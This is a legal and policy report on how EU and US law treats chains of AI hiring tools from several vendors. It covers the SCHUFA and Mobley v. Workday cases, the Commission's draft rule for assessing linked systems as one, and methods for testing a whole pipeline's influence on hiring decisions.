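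Classifying each component separately also spares harmless tools from high-risk requirements. The Commission would exempt software that schedules interviews or emails applicants to acknowledge their applications. Both tools are part of a hiring pipeline, and a rule that treated every tool in a high-risk pipeline as high-risk would require testing and documentation for them with almost no benefit. The Commission similarly defends its fixed list of high-risk uses as a way to avoid unnecessary burdens on most systems.

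Perhaps the best argument for component rules is that they already cover the tools that remove people. In the hiring example, the only AI tools that narrow the pool from 1,000 applicants to five are the ones that rank and score, and both are clearly high-risk under the Commission's draft. The organising and summarising tools don't reject anyone.

Organising tools supply the information that other tools and people use to reject applicants. A CV organiser that accurately records career breaks would probably be exempt in the EU, and Colorado's exclusion for organising tools could cover it too. The ranking tool that deducts points for those breaks would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but its vendor might test it on CV records from a different organiser that didn't record the breaks. Each vendor could then follow its own rules carefully without either testing the combination that the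 employer uses.

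## Court cases that treat advice as the decision

Judges in Europe and the US have held that giving advice can carry legal responsibility even when someone else signs the decision. Courts usually get involved after someone has lost a loan or a job, so they can examine how far the formal decision-maker relied on the advice. Risk classification, by contrast, happens before anyone uses a tool.

### A credit score as an automated decision

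The German credit agency SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay loans and sends the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, known in court as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that lenders made the actual decisions.

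OQ complained to the data protection regulator in the state of Hesse, lost, and appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In effect, it bans such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents.

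In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges split Article 22 of the GDPR into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, which satisfied the second condition. For the third, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

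Under this reasoning, the decision happens at an earlier step. If a bank employee reads the application and signs the refusal, the bank can say that its decision was not solely automated, but it is much harder to say that about the score.

The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide that information. The bank might have to, but it generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. Splitting the work between two companies would generally leave the applicant without an explanation from either. An employer that buys a ranking tool and gets only a high-level summary of how it works is in much the same position as the bank.

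Credit scoring may still be lawful after the ruling under one of the exceptions. But the Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because the law regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

### What "draws strongly" leaves open

The CJEU did not specify how often a lender must follow a score for the score to count as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how banks use SCHUFA's scores. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank but not at another.

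The finding also measures how often the bank's decisions agree with the score, which can differ from how much the score influences them. Suppose 100 people with low scores apply to a bank and it refuses 97 of them. If it would have refused 90 of those 97 anyway because of their incomes, the score changed seven outcomes, but if it would have refused only 20, the score changed 77. The bank refuses people with low scores in almost all cases under either scenario. The judges also described the score as playing a "determining role", which fits the second scenario better, but they did not require evidence of what the bank would have done without the score.

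It is also unclear what happens when a lender relies on only some of the scores. A bank might reject everyone with a low score and have its staff study the remaining applications. It then draws strongly on the score for the low-scoring applicants, but perhaps not for the others.

The CJEU ruled on credit checks again in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation given to the customer must let her understand and challenge the decision.

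To do that, a company has to describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that people can tell which of their data it used, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court weighs the secret against the person's rights. A company can no longer refuse to explain a score simply by citing trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did with OQ.

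An explanation of one tool may still leave out the reason for a rejection. In the hiring example, an applicant might learn that the scoring tool compared her interview answers with the selection criteria. She wouldn't learn that the drafting tool, not the manager, had made five years' experience a requirement. The scoring tool's vendor probably wouldn't know either.

### The cat's paw doctrine

US courts have dealt with a similar problem among people. American lawyers call a discrimination case a "cat's paw" case if a biased supervisor influences an unbiased manager who makes the final decision. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire, and the cat burns its paws while the monkey runs off with the chestnuts.

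The leading example is the US Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist, and two of his superiors resented his military duties. One, Janice Mulally, gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that he said did not exist. The warning required him to report to a supervisor whenever he had no patients. The other, Michael Korenchuk, later told Linda Buck, the head of human resources, that Staub had left his desk without telling anyone. Staub said he had left Korenchuk a voicemail.

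Buck read Staub's personnel file and fired him. Staub complained that Mulally had invented the grounds for the warning, but Buck kept to her decision without asking Mulally about it. Nobody accused Buck herself of bias.

A jury awarded Staub $57,640, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. It held that the hospital was liable only if Buck had relied blindly on one biased source, and found that she had not, because she had also read the file and spoken to one of Staub's co-workers. The Supreme Court rejected that rule but left the appeals court to consider whether the hospital should get a new trial.

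Under the Supreme Court's test, an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to an employee's military service and intends the act to lead to a dismissal or similar penalty, and if the act is a *proximate cause* (a sufficiently direct cause) of that penalty. The supervisor must normally be acting within the scope of the job.

Buck's own judgement did not break the causal chain, because an injury can have several proximate causes. Otherwise, an employer could avoid liability by having an official isolated from its supervisors read the personnel file before each dismissal, even if biased supervisors had written what was in it.

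For the same reason, an independent investigation is not an automatic defence. The employer escapes liability if it proves that it dismissed the person for reasons unrelated to the biased act. But the biased report may still be a cause if the investigator takes it into account without establishing that the dismissal was otherwise justified. Buck's review had this weakness because the file she checked contained Mulally's warning. A hiring manager's check of a low score against an AI summary may have a similar weakness if both leave out the same achievement.

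Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed that Staub should win his appeal but wanted a narrower rule. He would hold an employer liable if the official making the decision rubber-stamped a biased recommendation or ignored signs of bias, but not if the official had conducted a reasonable investigation. He compared the official to a judge, who can believe a witness without giving the witness any power to decide. The majority replied that a supervisor, unlike a witness, acts on the employer's behalf.

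The test does not transfer directly to AI, because a ranking tool has no hostility towards anyone and no intent to cause a rejection. It would be easier to apply if a supervisor deliberately set up the tool to exclude reservists. The Court also left open whether an employer is liable for the bias of a co-worker who has no authority over the employee. The most relevant part of *Staub* for AI is its account of causation, in which a person's review does not by itself cancel the influence of earlier advice.

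### Mobley v. Workday

A *disparate impact* claim alleges that a practice puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, and it does not require proof of intent to discriminate. The best-known case of this kind about AI hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, which has been before a federal court in California since 2023.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's recruitment software, and has gotten none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, and Workday replied that it only sells software.

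The main theory of the case relies on federal discrimination laws, which define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing who gets an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had argued for a similar approach, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*.

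Lin distinguished Workday's tools from ordinary office software. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort people by birthdate and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's vendor is not an agent, because the software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's allegedly does take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

At the hearing, Lin had also asked about a vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not an agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable. The CJEU worried about a similar gap in the SCHUFA case, where the company that knew how the score worked had no duty to explain it.

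Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that the company finds candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. At this stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin did not find that Workday had discriminated or that any employer had in fact delegated hiring to it.

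The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim against Workday. Workday had objected that employers choose which AI features to use and how much weight to give them. Judge Lin replied that the applicants shared the central complaint that biased recommendations had made them compete on unequal terms. An applicant could qualify without being automatically rejected, for example if the employer received a "low" rating from the feature that matches skills to jobs.

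The 2026 rulings mostly let the case continue. In March, Lin confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. She dismissed some other claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, HR Dive reported. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the lawyer Heather Bussing concluded that the order changed little and thought the plaintiffs would amend their complaint. In June, Lin kept the claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

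The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to reject those classes and break up the group suing over age, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of those 15,000 people, and that employers had made all the decisions.

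Workday also said that applicants described the same rejections and silence whether or not an employer had switched on a disputed feature, which 112 employers had done and nearly 500 had not. These accounts are weak evidence about the feature's effect because they come from people who joined a lawsuit about being rejected. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at similar employers with and without the feature. Workday says the data the parties have exchanged does not include age.

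Workday also argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. In 2025, Lin treated the AI recommendations as one "unified policy", but said Workday could later present evidence that they did not work in a unified way. If she now accepts that evidence, the applicants may have to show separately that each feature disadvantaged them.

Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated or whether Workday is liable.

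### Five tools from five vendors

The next table applies the European and Californian reasoning to the hiring example, with each tool from a different vendor. It leaves out the cat's paw test, which would depend on whether a biased person was behind a tool.

| Tool | Automated decision under Article 22? | Vendor an agent, as in *Mobley*? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting tool | Probably not, because it handles no applicant's data | Probably not, if the employer adopts the criteria |
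| Organising tool | Doubtful, because it evaluates nobody | Probably not, because it resembles a spreadsheet |
| Ranking tool | Probably, for the 950 it excludes | Probably |
| Summarising tool | Unclear | Unclear, because it may influence the choice without recommending anyone |
| Scoring tool | Probably, if the manager seldom looks beyond its five names | Probably |

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions may cover the ranking tool even without the SCHUFA reasoning. If nobody looks at the 950 applicants below the cut-off, the employer itself has rejected them automatically. The GDPR's introduction gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example of such a decision.

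The drafting tool is the easiest to miss. Lin excluded applicants whom Workday's software had screened only on criteria the employer alone had selected. If the drafting tool adds "five years' experience required" and the manager approves it without noticing the addition, the criterion will look like the employer's own choice.

All these approaches work best when one tool has a large effect. Suppose the manager has no final score, weighs the outputs of all five tools, and offers a last interview to anyone worth at least 70 points. One older applicant would be worth 80 if every tool treated her fairly. If the ranking tool alone takes off 15 points, she gets 65 and misses the interview. Correcting that tool would get her the interview, so a court can identify the cause fairly easily.

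Now suppose each of the five tools takes three points off. She still gets 65, but correcting any one tool raises her only to 68. Every vendor can truthfully say that she would have missed the interview even without its mistake.

Under the SCHUFA test, the manager might not draw strongly on any single output. The CJEU's concern that companies could avoid the law by dividing up the work would support treating the five outputs together, but SCHUFA involved one score from one agency. The cat's paw test would not be met because nobody intended the rejection. The Supreme Court was also reluctant to combine one person's motive with another's act, so it might not readily combine five small contributions from different companies.

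But the law in *Staub* includes a better comparison. Once an employee shows that military service was a motivating factor, the employer must prove that it would have done the same if the employee had no military service. That removes the effect of the bias from the whole process, not just from one supervisor's report. The same comparison would remove all five of the older applicant's deductions and give her 80 points.

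Disparate impact law is another way to examine the whole process. Plaintiffs normally have to identify the specific practice that caused the disadvantage, and three points from one vendor may be too small an effect to prove. But since 1991, Title VII, the main federal law on race and sex discrimination at work, has let plaintiffs challenge a decision-making process as one practice if they show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. This rule is more useful against the employer, which runs the process, than against a vendor that supplied one part. It might be harder to use against an employer that keeps good records of each tool's output, because those records could allow the parts to be analyzed separately.

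### Liability after harm and classification before use

The EU AI Act classifies a tool by what it is for, so its classification doesn't determine liability, which depends on what happened to someone. A CV organiser that qualifies for the Act's exemption can still contribute to unlawful discrimination, and a high-risk ranking tool may never harm anyone.

Article 22 falls somewhere between the two. Its ban applies whether or not anyone complains, but under the SCHUFA ruling, whether it covers a vendor can depend on what the vendor's customers do with the output. A vendor with 300 customers might be making automated decisions for the 40 that follow its scores closely and only giving advice to the rest. It would need to monitor how customers use its scores to know which duties it has.

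Lawsuits are a slow way to find these problems. Mobley's earliest applications date from 2017, and the court still hasn't decided whether the software discriminated against him. Rejected applicants rarely know which tools assessed them, so many people with good claims will never sue.

But a court can obtain evidence that no single company would normally have. Workday's contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data unless a court orders it to. In a dispute over five tools, a judge could order the employer and all five vendors to produce their records, so that the tools could be tested together.

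## The EU's draft rule for assessing linked AI systems as one

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI propose that some tools that work together should count as one system before anyone uses them, whereas a court can examine tools together only after someone has sued. The proposed rule, in paragraphs 75, 76 and 90, comes closer to the idea of joint influence than rules that assess each component separately.

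### When several tools count as one system

Paragraph 75 comes down to three questions:

1. Do several AI systems form part of a more complex AI system?
2. Does their "combined intended purpose or joint outputs" materially influence an individual decision?
3. Is the combination intended for one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment?

If the answer to all three is yes, the Commission treats the combination as a single high-risk system. A tool inside it loses any exemption it would have had on its own for doing a minor task, such as arranging data. The aim is to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a product into parts that look harmless.

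The "or" in the second question makes the rule much stronger. The rule can apply to a vendor's products if their outputs together settle who gets an interview, even if the vendor describes each product as a clerical aid. It also covers overlapping tools that seem to have no influence when tested separately.

The Commission doesn't say how much influence counts as material or what to compare the outputs with. Its wording also varies. Paragraph 75 refers to influence on "an individual decision" and then on "key aspects of the decisions", while paragraph 76 refers to "the examination of an individual case". The last phrase is probably the broadest, because a tool can change what an official looks at without changing the decision.

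The rule also covers AI agents if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Suppose an agent opens a batch of applications, has one model extract the work histories and another summarise them, and then invites twelve people to interview. The whole sequence would count as one high-risk system because the agent has chosen whom to interview, even though no step is called "ranking".

Paragraph 90 repeats the rule less carefully. It refers readers to paragraph 72, which explains when a system evaluates "natural persons", though the Commission presumably meant paragraph 75. It also omits the condition that the overall system must serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, it removes the exemption from any tool in a complex interconnected system, such as an agentic one. An automatic email acknowledging a job application could then become high-risk because an agent sent it. The version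 in paragraph 75 is more sensible.

The two paragraphs also differ on whether the combination (paragraph 75) or the individual tool (paragraph 90) becomes high-risk. This makes little difference if one vendor supplies everything. If five vendors each supply a tool, paragraph 75 suggests that one company should be responsible for the combination, while paragraph 90 could leave each vendor with a high-risk product.

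### Procedural tools that stay exempt

Under paragraph 76, a strictly procedural or preparatory tool linked to a high-risk system can stay exempt only if it is "genuinely separable" from that system and does not "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence how someone examines a case.

The European Commission doesn't define "separable". It could mean that the other tools would work without this one, or just that customers can buy it separately. A CV organiser would probably pass either test, so its exemption depends mostly on whether it feeds an influential output. If a ranking tool works from the organiser's records, it does, and the organiser loses its exemption.

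That condition would leave very few exemptions if read too broadly. The AI Act's introduction lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a procedural task, and people normally structure data because they intend to use it. A workable reading is that the exemption applies if a person uses the tool's output directly and can easily check it against the originals, but not if another AI tool turns that output into a score, a shortlist or a summary.

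To fall outside the high-risk rules altogether, a component must be separable, enter service independently and contribute nothing to a high-risk purpose. Providers of such components do not have to complete even the paperwork required for an exempt tool.

### Connecting exempt tools to a ranking tool

The Commission exempts each tool in the next table when it stands alone. The table shows what would probably happen if an employer connected these tools to the ranking and summarising tools from the hiring example. The Commission has not worked through this case.

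| Tool | How it is connected | Exemption |
|---|---|---|
| CV organiser | The ranking tool scores its records | Lost |
| Tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's list of qualifications | The ranking tool scores CVs against its text | Probably lost |
| Accreditation checker | Staff follow up each "not confirmed" by hand | Probably kept |
| Accreditation checker | The ranking tool removes anyone "not confirmed" | Lost |
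| Interview scheduler | It receives names after the selection | Kept |
| Acknowledgement emails | They go to every applicant | Kept |

The job-description tool is close to one of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system, a tool that writes a job description, evaluates CVs against it and recommends candidates. The Commission had a single product in mind, but splitting the work between two products would be a poor reason to classify it differently. The vendor's best argument is that a recruiter chose the qualifications and the AI only phrased them. That argument is stronger if the ranking tool uses the recruiter's original list.

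The accreditation checker appears twice because its effect depends on what happens to a "not confirmed" result. In the Commission's example, staff follow up any problem by hand. Without that step, a lawyer who joined the bar under a previous surname could lose the job because of a mismatch that nobody looked into.

Even the scheduler could lose its exemption if it did more than logistics. In the Commission's example, it lets candidates ask for a sign-language interpreter or a longer interview. If it passed those requests to the summarising tool, the manager could learn of a disability from an AI summary and judge the candidate differently.

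The ranking tool is high-risk whatever the employer connects to it, so in these cases the rule mainly changes how much of the chain the tests must cover. The organiser that records career breaks and the ranking tool that penalises them would need testing together, so testing the ranking tool on another vendor's records wouldn't be enough.

### A chain made only of exempt tools

The outcome is less clear when no tool in the chain is high-risk alone. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a law firm, and 200 of them have the five years' experience and bar membership it requires. The firm uses only a CV organiser, an accreditation checker and a scheduler, all similar to the exempt examples.

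The organiser understates the experience of 20 of the 200. A recruiter searches its database for "five years or more" and finds the other 180. The checker fails to match nine of them with the register, and nobody follows up. The scheduler offers 60 interview slots to the remaining 171, first come, first served. (To keep the numbers simple, assume that no unqualified applicant gets through by mistake.)

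With only 60 slots, 140 qualified applicants would have missed out under any method. But the organiser and the checker excluded 29 qualified applicants by mistake, and the scheduler's rule favoured whoever replied fastest. Although the chain didn't score or rank anyone, it largely determined who got an interview.

The joint outputs clearly influenced individual decisions, and recruitment is on the Annex III list. But the tools may not form "a more complex AI system", since a recruiter typed the search and passed the names along. The search that removed most of the 1,000 may also have been an ordinary database query. The European Commission notes that some software, including some automated decision-making systems, doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI.

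There is a good argument for applying the rule anyway. The law firm's chain does much the same job as one of the Commission's high-risk examples, a sourcing tool that returns a shortlist of people who match recruiters' criteria, such as years of experience. If splitting the sourcing tool into an organiser and a search took it outside the rules, providers could use the kind of workaround that paragraph 75 is supposed to prevent.

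That argument is strongest when one vendor sells the chain as a package, and still fairly strong when an employer automates the links. When staff carry the outputs from one product to the next, a vendor can reasonably reply that no combined system exists, even though applicants would get the same results.

### Chains that an employer assembles later

A provider has to classify its system by *intended purpose* before putting it on the market. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. An employer may connect the system to other products a year later, but at launch the organiser's vendor can truthfully say that it built the tool for recruiters to search.

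Horion, a legal expert, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that the draft prevents "artificial segmentation", because classification must reflect the combined impact of the system "as deployed". Assessing the deployed system would be a better test of risk, but it is hard to reconcile with requiring the provider to classify the system before anyone deploys it. The two approaches produce the same classification mainly when one company designs the whole combination.

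A vendor can't avoid responsibility by presenting a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything, because the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service wouldn't remove that responsibility either if the sales materials show the system shortlisting candidates.

Article 25(1) of the Act gives a provider's duties to another company in three situations.

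| What the company does | Hiring example |
|---|---|
| Puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market | A recruitment agency sells the ranking tool as its own |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | An employer retrains the ranking tool on its past hires |
| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | An employer uses a general-purpose chatbot to shortlist applicants |

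It is unclear whether connecting two tools fits any of these. An employer that sets the accreditation checker to reject people automatically has probably changed the checker's purpose. But if the employer sends the organiser's records to a ranking tool, the organiser is still organising CVs. The connection might be a substantial modification of the ranking tool if its vendor did not plan for that data source and the change affects whether the tool meets the Act's requirements.

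An employer might also become a provider under the Act's ordinary definition rather than through Article 25. If the linked tools are one AI system, the employer that linked them has arguably developed a new system and put it into service for its own use. This seems to follow from paragraph 75, but the Commission doesn't say so. It is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

Becoming a provider would be a heavy burden for an employer, which would have to document and test a combination of products without knowing how the vendors built them. The vendors can't see the whole chain either. A company that sells the central recruitment platform, which other tools plug into, may see the most of it, but it is responsible for the whole chain only if it is the provider of the combination.

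Article 25 also requires the original vendor to give a new provider information and technical access. But that duty doesn't apply if the vendor has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious vendor could put such a clause in every contract, which might leave the employer with a provider's duties but without the documents needed to meet them.

An employer that doesn't become a provider still has some responsibility for the links. The deployer of a high-risk system must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer with a high-risk ranking tool therefore has a reason to check the organiser's records. This duty doesn't apply if every tool in the chain is exempt.

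### Decisions outside the high-risk list

Paragraph 75 has no effect unless the combined tools are used for a purpose on the Annex III list, however much influence they have together. Suppose five linked tools read a company's accounts, summarise them, score the company and recommend refusing it a loan, and the bank always follows the recommendation. The tools may have decisive influence, but the European Commission says that assessing a company's creditworthiness isn't high-risk. This holds even if the bank also assesses an owner who is backing the loan. A similar set of tools that assessed people applying for personal loans would be high-risk.

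The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses, or change the conditions for exemptions, without a new act of Parliament and the member states. Other laws, including those on discrimination and automated decisions, can also apply to a chain outside the list.

### Responses to the consultation

The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (2026) accepts the aim of preventing circumvention but considers "material influence" too vague. It expects that companies will struggle to tell where a system ends and who is responsible for it, especially when AI agents from different vendors work alongside open-source components and rule-based tools. It also worries that if the combined system profiles people, every tool connected to it could count as high-risk, because a system that profiles people can't be exempt.

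These are fair criticisms of the wording, but the chamber's proposed limit is less convincing. The chamber argues that agents automating routine tasks, such as passing on information, should not be presumed high-risk just because several AI components interact, as long as people review the final decisions. It is right that interaction alone is a poor test, but human review is also a poor test, given the evidence on how often reviewers defer to AI outputs or override them.

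BSA (2026), a trade association for business software companies, objects that paragraph 75 treats the developer of one component as the developer of the whole high-risk system. It wants responsibility for a high-risk use of a general-purpose tool to fall on the company that chooses that use. The objection fits paragraph 90 better than paragraph 75, which doesn't say who the provider of the combination is. Making the employer responsible would be fairer to a vendor that knows nothing about the other tools, but a small employer may be unable to do the work this requires.

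BSA also wants an objective threshold for material influence that excludes standard tools such as document summarisers. A threshold based on the task is much easier to apply than one based on influence. It would also exempt the summariser in the hiring example, no matter how heavily the manager relied on it.

ACT, an association of small app developers, makes a narrower request about summaries in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It wants an exemption for tools that summarise work a person has already completed, which would cover an interviewer's finished notes but probably not an applicant's CV. Its request to exempt "intake triage" is riskier, because triage can mean deciding whose application gets read first as well as sending forms to the right department.

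According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society group, wants the Commission to give more weight to automation bias. The group also argues that a system that materially influences decisions should never be exempt, even if it appears to meet one of the conditions for exemption. This rule would go further than paragraph 75 because it would apply to tools that work alone. It would also make classification less predictable, since vendors would have to estimate a tool's influence instead of pointing to the task it performs.

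Both the civil society group and ACT want the Commission to explain when a deployer becomes a provider. ACT wants assurance that ordinary configuration won't make a deployer a provider, and proposes that whoever defines the system's purpose and controls the relevant risk should be responsible for the exemption assessment. In a chain of systems from several vendors, one company may define the purpose while another controls the risk.

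Business groups also want protection for honest mistakes. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry proposes letting companies rely on their own assessment if they have openly documented how their components interact, with penalties only for deliberate misrepresentation. BSA proposes a transition period for mistakes made in good faith. Since the fines described in the draft are for misclassifying a system to get around the rules, protecting honest mistakes might weaken enforcement only slightly. It could also encourage vendors to disclose links between tools that authorities would otherwise have trouble finding.

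### Legal status and timetable

Like the draft of 19 May 2026, the European Commission's final guidelines won't be binding, because only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The final guidelines will probably still affect how authorities classify systems. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the draft the clearest indication so far of the approach authorities may take.

The consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than planned. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covers the Commission's work on the Act up to 24 November and mentions no adoption. The draft therefore appears to be the current version, and the Commission could still change all three paragraphs.

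The duties for high-risk systems on the Annex III list start on 2 December 2027. According to the draft, they cover a system already on the market or in service before 2 August 2026 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. BSA wants the 2 August 2026 cutoff moved to 2 December 2027 to match the postponed start of the duties.

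The exception for older systems could also complicate how the rules apply to linked tools. An employer might connect a CV organiser bought in 2025 to a ranking tool bought in 2028. If the connection counts as a significant change to the organiser's design, the new rules cover both tools. If it doesn't, the ranking tool may depend on records from a tool that never had to meet the new rules. The draft doesn't address this case.

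Some deployers will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it, and update the assessment if relevant circumstances change. This duty starts on 2 December 2027 too, and the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027, Uuk reports. The assessment must describe the process in which the deployer will use the system, so it could reveal links that no vendor knows about. But the duty mainly covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers, so most private employers would not have to describe their hiring chain.

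## How to test the influence of a whole pipeline

An employer can test its hiring pipeline as a whole even if no law requires it to. It usually holds the applications, the decisions and most of the intermediate outputs, while no single vendor has all of these. The same tests would work for loans or benefit claims with few changes.

### Mapping the pipeline backwards from the decision

The assessor should map the pipeline backward from the decision, because a list of the company's AI products would miss tools that nobody thinks of as part of hiring. The assessor asks what the manager looked at before choosing, where each item came from, and what inputs were used to produce it. The manager saw five names with scores and summaries. The scores depended on the selection criteria, which came from a drafting tool that the communications team may have bought for writing advertisements. The map should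 also include ordinary software, since a database search can determine which files the next AI tool receives.

For each person in the chain, the assessor records what appears on the screen by default, what else the person could open, and how often they open it. These can change over time. For example, if the vendor deletes interview recordings after 30 days, nobody can check a score after that.

The map also needs logs that show which version of each model produced each output. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a hazard analysis of AI-assisted safety tools, lists hazards that include an unlogged model call and outputs attributed to different model versions. Either fault would stop an assessor from rerunning a hiring case as it happened.

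Vendors' descriptions of their own products are unlikely to provide a complete map of the pipeline. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews by Widder and Nafus, which suggest that people who build AI components take responsibility only for the parts they directly control. Contracts may not fill the gaps. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited suppliers of recruitment AI. Its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* found that some had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters, usually under vague contracts. It also found suppliers with good practices.

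### Choosing reference outputs

The assessor then decides what will replace each tool's output. Each choice answers a different question.

| Reference output | What the test shows |
|---|---|
| The same tool's output, run again | How much the hire varies by chance |
| An experienced recruiter's work | Whether people would have hired someone else |
| A rival vendor's output | Whether the choice of vendor matters |
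| A random choice among qualified applicants | Whether this step affects the hire at all |
| The same output with a known fault corrected | Whether the fault changed the hire |

Running the same tool again can be useful because language models can give different answers to the same input. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes software that changes one step of an AI agent's work and reruns the rest. Shah notes that answers from models hosted by an outside company vary even on settings meant to remove randomness.

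Suppose replacing the tool's shortlist with a recruiter's changes the hire in 30 of 100 vacancies, but rerunning the unchanged pipeline changes it in 12. Some of the 30 changes are then probably due to chance. Subtracting 12 from 30 corrects for this only roughly, because the same vacancies may be close calls in both tests. But reporting 30% alone would exaggerate how much the recruiter and the tool disagree.

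### Replacing tools one at a time, in groups and together

Past vacancies are the safest place to start, because the test can't change who was hired. After each replacement, the later tools process the new material and a manager chooses again. The original manager may remember the candidates, so other managers should choose. They also need to judge the original version, because otherwise differences between managers will look like influence from the tools.

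Five tools give 2⁵ = 32 combinations of original and replaced outputs. Testing them all on 100 vacancies takes 3,200 decisions, or 1,600 hours at half an hour each. A smaller plan takes 350 hours and uses seven versions: the original, five with one tool replaced, and one with all five replaced. The assessor can then add any groups of tools that might overlap according to the map, such as ranking and scoring tools that both favour applicants from large firms.

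If there is time for only one comparison, it should replace all five tools at once, since tools that back each other up can seem to have little influence when tested alone. A language model could stand in for the manager to save time, but it may defer to the tools more or less than a person would.

Even testing 100 vacancies leaves a wide margin of error. If 30 hires change, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 40%. If none change, the true rate could still be about 3%.

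Changing an early step also means rerunning every later step, so an unimportant early step can seem to matter when a later one happens to come out differently. Shah's solution is to find the latest step at which a rerun still clearly changes the outcome. In hiring, this would be roughly the last point at which reconsidering an applicant could still have prevented the rejection.

Simulated applicants are useful for testing cases that are rare in the files, such as a career gap combined with a foreign qualification. They are less useful for estimating how often the tools change real hires, because that estimate depends on how many close calls the assessor has written into the data.

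### Counting errors and their severity

When the tools change who is hired, the new hire may be better, worse or about as good. A panel can judge this by comparing both people's full files without knowing which version of the pipeline selected each one. If 30 hires change and the panel prefers the person hired with the tools in 14 cases, the person hired by recruiters alone in 6 and neither in 10, the tools have a lot of influence and seem to improve hiring overall.

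Later job performance would be better evidence, but it exists only for people who got the job. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in bail decisions, where nobody can observe how a person would have behaved under a decision the judge didn't make. It shows that randomly showing or hiding the AI's recommendation makes it possible to compare the error rates with and without it, even when neither rate is known.

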